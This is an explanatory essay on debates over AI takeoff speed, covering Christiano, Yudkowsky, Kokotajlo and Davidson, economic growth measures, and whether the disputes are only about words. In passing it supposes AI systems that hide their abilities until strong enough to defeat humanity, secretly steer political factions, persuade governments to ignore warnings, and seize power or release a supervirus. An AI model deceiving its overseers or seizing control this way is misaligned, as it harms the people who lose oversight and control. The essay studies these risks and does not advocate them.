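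Yudkowsky also thought that governments would keep useful AI out of the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if most of the delay is in approval. He pointed out that open borders and more housing could already raise output enormously, and that governments prevent both. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a deceptive AI that needed another year to become powerful enough to defeat humanity might also pretend to be weaker in the meantime, so its real abilities would not affect output.

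In his main reply, Christiano said he expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output was comparable to that of humans. He estimated that AI would then take about a year to double its impact. If its impact were already doubling every ten seconds, AI should have overtaken people much earlier, when it was improving at about their pace. In AI research, systems might first double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that.

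Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI research well enough to identify such a point. Christiano suggested tracking the rate of the fall in computing power needed for a given task. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting but saw no clear connection to anything important.

Christiano's argument assumes that people use AI as it becomes useful, and he accepted that a hard takeoff is very likely if they don't. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started, progress could jump. This strengthens the objection about regulation. Delays in approving medicines or self-driving cars would keep AI's benefits out of economic output, while delays in using AI for AI research could make the takeoff more abrupt. But AI companies can use their own systems for research without approval, so delays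 in approving products seem more likely.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AI investment and revenue, which are easier to check than doubling times. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment, and probably trillions in revenue, before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his model. Investment and revenue on that scale would therefore count against his view even if world output were still growing at its usual rate.

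### Kokotajlo's case against output

Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, which he thinks will probably come before growth in world output speeds up. His objection therefore doesn't depend on the world ending suddenly.

AI would cause both events, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI may have to be cheaper than human workers in millions of jobs, and companies may have to build factories and robots. An AI that secretly guides a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day, and one copy might be enough. AI could also bring about the point of no return without taking power, by persuading governments to ignore the few people who warn about it. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI secret, so it contributes little to ordinary production.

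He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and anyone else would have found this very hard to reverse. By his account, growth in world output did not clearly speed up until around 1850.

A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700 if one looked at the right countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even 0.14% was very fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while typical estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, and came to think the precedent supported his view less strongly. But his general argument doesn't depend on the precedent, since the leading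 country's output could also lag behind a political takeover.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected output to speed up before the point of no return. One reason was that AI products would take much less time to develop than past ones, so companies could deploy each generation before a much better one arrived. The disagreement is partly about how quickly companies adopt technology. Another commenter noted that major technologies such as steam and electricity can reduce output at first, while businesses pay to reorganise around them.

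Kokotajlo would instead define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning shots (smaller failures that alert people to the danger), whether the important people recognise the risk, and whether power is spread among many actors. He admits that this is less precise than a doubling time, but thinks refining a vague measure of what matters is better than using an exact measure of something else. His conditions are more useful for planning, but they would be a poor basis for a bet because two people could disagree about whether the important people had recognised the risk.

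### Which goods count

Economists need prices to add up cars, haircuts and software, and the total depends on which goods they include. One reader asked what would happen if AI made half of the goods in a typical basket extremely cheap and the other half only slightly cheaper.

Suppose the basket costs $100, split evenly between the two halves, and the price of the second half falls by 10%, to $45. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $50, and $100 buys two baskets. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $45, and $100 buys about 2.2 baskets. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do for half the economy therefore has little effect on how many baskets the same money buys.

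Economists can update the basket as spending changes, but the problem remains because people spend a smaller share of their money on things that have become almost free. Output also leaves out whatever nobody sells, so an AI that secretly built its own machines might add nothing to it.

### Current growth

Current figures show neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling of world output. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projects world growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, down from 3.5% growth in 2025. At 3.2% a year, output would take about 22 years to double.

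The projections do make a slow takeoff in the next few years look difficult. If the OECD's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are right, output would have to grow by about 37% in each of 2029 and 2030 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2030. Anyone who expects a one-year doubling to begin by then should expect a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, unless the forecasts are badly wrong.

The figures are much less informative about what AI can do. Fewer than 10% of people use AI every day at work, Xinhua reports, and most companies that have adopted it have not yet reorganised around it. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. Spending on AI is already raising growth, and would do so for a while even if the systems turned out to be useless, while high energy prices are reducing it.

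Christiano's model also produces ordinary growth shortly before a takeoff. If AI output triples every year, total output grows by only 3.3% in the year ending five years before AI output matches all human output.

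## Which takeoff disagreements are about words

Some disputes about whether takeoff will be slow or fast may only be about what those words mean. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for such cases and introduces the problem with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so separating the two meanings settles the dispute.

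Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. To test for this, the parties stop using the word and check whether they still disagree about any part of the original argument. If they do, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they don't, it was probably verbal. The exceptions are very basic words such as "good", which may have no substitute in the language.

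If people restate their disagreement without "takeoff" and the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they give up that word too. They are likely to say "AGI" or "superintelligence" instead, which are hardly clearer. Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is arguing, so "Takeoff will be slow" could start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another.

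### One scenario under Barnett's definitions

Suppose a lab builds human-level AI in January 2030 and turns it into strong superintelligence by July 2031. Its systems improve at about the pace expected from the previous decade's trend. World output grows by 3% a year until July 2031, then doubles over the next twelve months. The table applies the definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, except for semihard takeoff, which has no measure.

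| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | Moderate | The lab took 18 months to get from human level to strong superintelligence |
| Continuous takeoff | Continuous | AI progress followed its earlier trend |
| Christiano's doubling criterion | Fast | Output rose by only 12.6% in the four years before the one-year doubling |
| No takeoff | No | Growth went far above 30% a year |
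| Hard takeoff (foom) | Possibly hard | It depends on whether the rest of the world could control the AI |
| Hansonian "slow" takeoff | Only if rivals were close behind | Hanson expects no project to get far ahead |
| Individual or collective takeoff | Individual, unless rivals were close behind | Only one lab appears in the scenario |
| Baumann's soft takeoff | Depends on the kind of time | AI's share of the economy rose quickly by the calendar |
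| Drexler's takeoff | Unclear | The AI could be one general system or many services |
| Event horizon | Not reached, at least for AI's abilities | People who extrapolated the trend were right |
| Accelerating change | Only if the trend was a smooth exponential | Kurzweil's view requires that shape |

In Baumann's entry, AI's share of the economy goes from almost nothing to about half in one year if AI produces all the extra output. That is fast by the calendar. In economic time, where growth of 3.5% counts as a year, the lab's 18 months last about 1.3 years and the following twelve months last about 20 years.

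Imagine two historians in 2035. One calls this takeoff "moderate" and the other calls it "fast". Asked to avoid those words, the first says that the lab needed 18 months, and the second says that output doubled in one year without first doubling over four years. Each accepts the other's statement, so their dispute was verbal. Two other historians who argue about whether the takeoff was "hard" might still disagree without using that word, for instance about whether a rival two months behind could have stopped the lab.

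The first two historians agree so easily partly because the events are over. In 2028, one might have expected an economic boom before superintelligence and the other no boom at all. They would then have been using "slow" and "fast" to make different predictions.

### Odds that change with the definition

In an online discussion of his and others' forecasts, Kokotajlo put 70% on a hard takeoff and 30% on a soft one, using what he called the intuitive definition. He said he would put about 85% on a fast takeoff under Christiano's doubling criterion. His expectations about the world were the same in both cases, so he must have put at least 15% on futures that are soft in the intuitive sense but fast in Christiano's.

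Kokotajlo cited reasons that another participant, Rob Bensinger, gave when describing Yudkowsky's view. For output to double over four years first, AI has to become powerful enough to cause the doubling without becoming superintelligent in the meantime. People also have to use it across much of the economy, and regulators have to let them.

The discussion had set Kokotajlo's 70% for a hard takeoff beside 30% for Christiano, a gap of 40 percentage points. But 30% was Christiano's original figure for the doubling criterion, and on that measure the gap was 55 points. In this case, loose vocabulary made two people seem closer than they were. (Christiano's later figure of 40–50% would narrow the gap again.)

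Davidson's 2023 forecasts also depend on what he counts. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he mainly measured the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave separate odds for tasks across the economy and for tasks in AI research, and showed how the economy-wide odds would change if AGI were easier to train. All these odds assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and he warned that they were not robust.

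| Chance that takeoff lasts less than | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research | Tasks across the economy, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The columns for the economy and for AI research describe the same expected future. Davidson thinks AI will automate AI research before it automates the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it should be able to do more than 20% of AI research, and progress will already be faster. Takeoff measured by research tasks therefore starts earlier and lasts longer.

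The last column reflects a different belief about the world. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with the methods of 2020 would take $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations. If it took about $10^{31}$, his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year would rise by 15 percentage points. Counting research tasks instead of economic ones lowers it by 15 points. So the choice of definition changes the probability about as much here as a 100,000-fold change in the estimated training requirement.

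Davidson also separates capabilities takeoff, or how fast AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, or how fast its effects grow. He expected capabilities takeoff to take about three years. If developers manage to align AGI, he weakly expected it to take about ten years to go from actually using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. His reasons were that new technologies usually spread slowly, workers and companies that stand to lose will resist, and people will be reluctant to hand over decisions.

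If developers fail to align AGI, Davidson expected the reverse, with impact growing faster than capabilities, because AI systems that could seize power would not wait for people to deploy them. Forecasts of three years and ten years are compatible because they are about different kinds of takeoff. Which kind will be faster is a factual question, and the answer depends on whether developers align AGI.

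### Attempts to fix the vocabulary

Chalmers notes that agreement can be verbal too. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that many people at the company thought the safest path combined short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* interprets this as probably meaning a takeoff that is both slow and continuous. Someone who wants extra years to pass laws and someone who wants to avoid sudden jumps could both agree with Altman, but disagree about whether a smooth six-month takeoff would be slow enough.

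About a dozen later posts and comments link to Barnett's list, including one about the meaning of "discontinuity" and one about takeoff scenarios for digital minds. Other writers on the problem did not start from his list. Joseph Carlsmith, for example, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), was responding to a wider literature that emphasised especially dramatic scenarios.

Carlsmith calls a takeoff fast if AI's abilities escalate very rapidly, and discontinuous if they escalate much faster than past trends would have predicted. A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else. He also asks whether feedback loops, in which AI speeds up AI development, drive the change, and whether a single system is improving itself. A takeoff could be fast but continuous, spread across many actors and driven by something other than these loops.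 Carlsmith had met people who assumed that AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if a takeoff had some combination of these features.

Like Shah's three axes, these distinctions describe the 2030 scenario better than "slow" or "fast". The scenario is continuous, perhaps concentrated, and may or may not involve feedback loops. But the distinctions don't specify how fast "very rapidly" is, which would require a number.

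In 2024, the LessWrong user Raemon published *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, repeating a complaint he had made years before rather than starting from Barnett's list. He worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and think powerful AI was far away. Chalmers allows that a verbal dispute can have serious practical effects like this when a word has strong associations, as "torture" and "terrorism" do.

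One reader had already seen something similar to what Raemon feared would happen. The reader remembered many people who thought Yudkowsky's view was silly and Christiano's "slow" takeoff was much more sensible. But the reader understood Christiano to mean something like the Industrial Revolution at 100 times the speed, with 150 years of change in 18 months. Another reader thought Christiano had expected something more like five to ten years, which is still very fast for a change of that size.

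Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", and polled readers on these and other pairs of terms. One reply pointed out that a smooth takeoff can still be short. If training superintelligence takes $10^{34}$ operations, and training the first AI able to transform the world takes about a third as many, the two systems could arrive only a year apart even if progress is smooth.

Another reader argued that any pair of words is too coarse, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. This reader preferred to name a start and an end and then estimate the time between them. The interval the reader cared about most begins when senior officials realize that superintelligence is approaching and ends when a set of AI systems becomes capable of taking over the world. Governments are most likely to take unprecedented action during this interval.

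A third suggestion was to give three numbers: the years until transformative AI, the years from then until fully human-level AI, and the years from then until superhuman AI. The person who proposed this gave 1.5/1/0.5 as of mid-2024. A friend's expectations were more like 4/2/0.1, and some other people's were like 20/80/never. The friend expects human-level AI to arrive later than the proposer does, but expects superhuman AI to follow much sooner after it. Neither "slow" nor "fast" would convey both expectations.

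Numbers like these are only as clear as the milestones they refer to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists several, including "top human-expert dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ryan Greenblatt introduced this milestone, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, adopted it in a December 2025 update to its forecasting model.

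Another common milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", compares AI with a typical worker in most professions. AI should reach that level earlier, so a takeoff that starts there and ends at superintelligence will last longer. Cotra similarly argues in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect seem longer.

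### Disagreements that remain

Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree after they give up the word "takeoff". Christiano thinks weaker AI will probably transform the economy before stronger AI can take over the world, and Yudkowsky sees no particular need for that to happen. A reader of Raemon's post proposed calling the two events "economic" and "atomic" takeoff. "Atomic" takeoff covers any drastic physical act by an AI, such as releasing a supervirus or destroying the computer chips it doesn't control. The reader thought both men expect an atomic takeoff eventually but disagree about whether an economic one will come first.

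Agreeing on how AI's abilities will develop wouldn't fully settle this, since regulation or deceptive AI could keep smooth progress from showing up in growth figures. The two men also disagree about that development. Both think AI will speed up AI research. But according to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, and he expects the mediocre AI to have large effects of its own.

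Davidson gave about a 15% chance that some AI could disempower humanity before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work on AI research. Automating about 6% of cognitive tasks would add that much, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of them before it became that dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks AI could take over without an economic boom first, so he would presumably give a higher probability.

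Kokotajlo's dispute with Christiano is partly verbal. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by output, which is partly an argument about which definition is most useful. Chalmers discusses a similar dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, which people could settle by agreeing on how astronomers should use the word "planet". But Kokotajlo also predicts that the point of no return will probably come before output speeds up, and that prediction could prove false under any definition of takeoff.

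Cotra restates the debate as a question about physical technology. If, in 2028, AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? On the fast view she describes, AI first spends months improving itself, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years. She suspects most sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or only keep its previous pace. These answers differ enormously, even though the question doesn't mention takeoff, AGI or superintelligence.

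Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI forecasts in general. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because a capability can exist long before it changes the economy. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

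Yet people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament in which skilled generalist forecasters and subject experts discussed AI risk for months and still disagreed substantially. Such long, structured discussion should have exposed most misunderstandings about words, so this is fairly good evidence of a factual disagreement, though about AI risk rather than takeoff.

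Language models wrote most of the RAND report's text, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report synthesises published work, and its "some, but not all" is a judgement rather than a measurement. In one place, it also misdescribes Davidson's model as forecasting the time from human-level to substantially superhuman AI. That is close to Bostrom's definition of takeoff, whereas Davidson's main measure ends when AI reaches human level.

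The report defines takeoff as growth in AI's abilities and still finds a wide range of views. Some people expect AI that automates AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks. Others think superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI that can automate research, because research has diminishing returns or has to wait for hardware and data. The report suggests tracking how much AI research is automated, but AI companies keep the most informative data private. Even good data could leave both sides unconvinced, because more automation might be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress.
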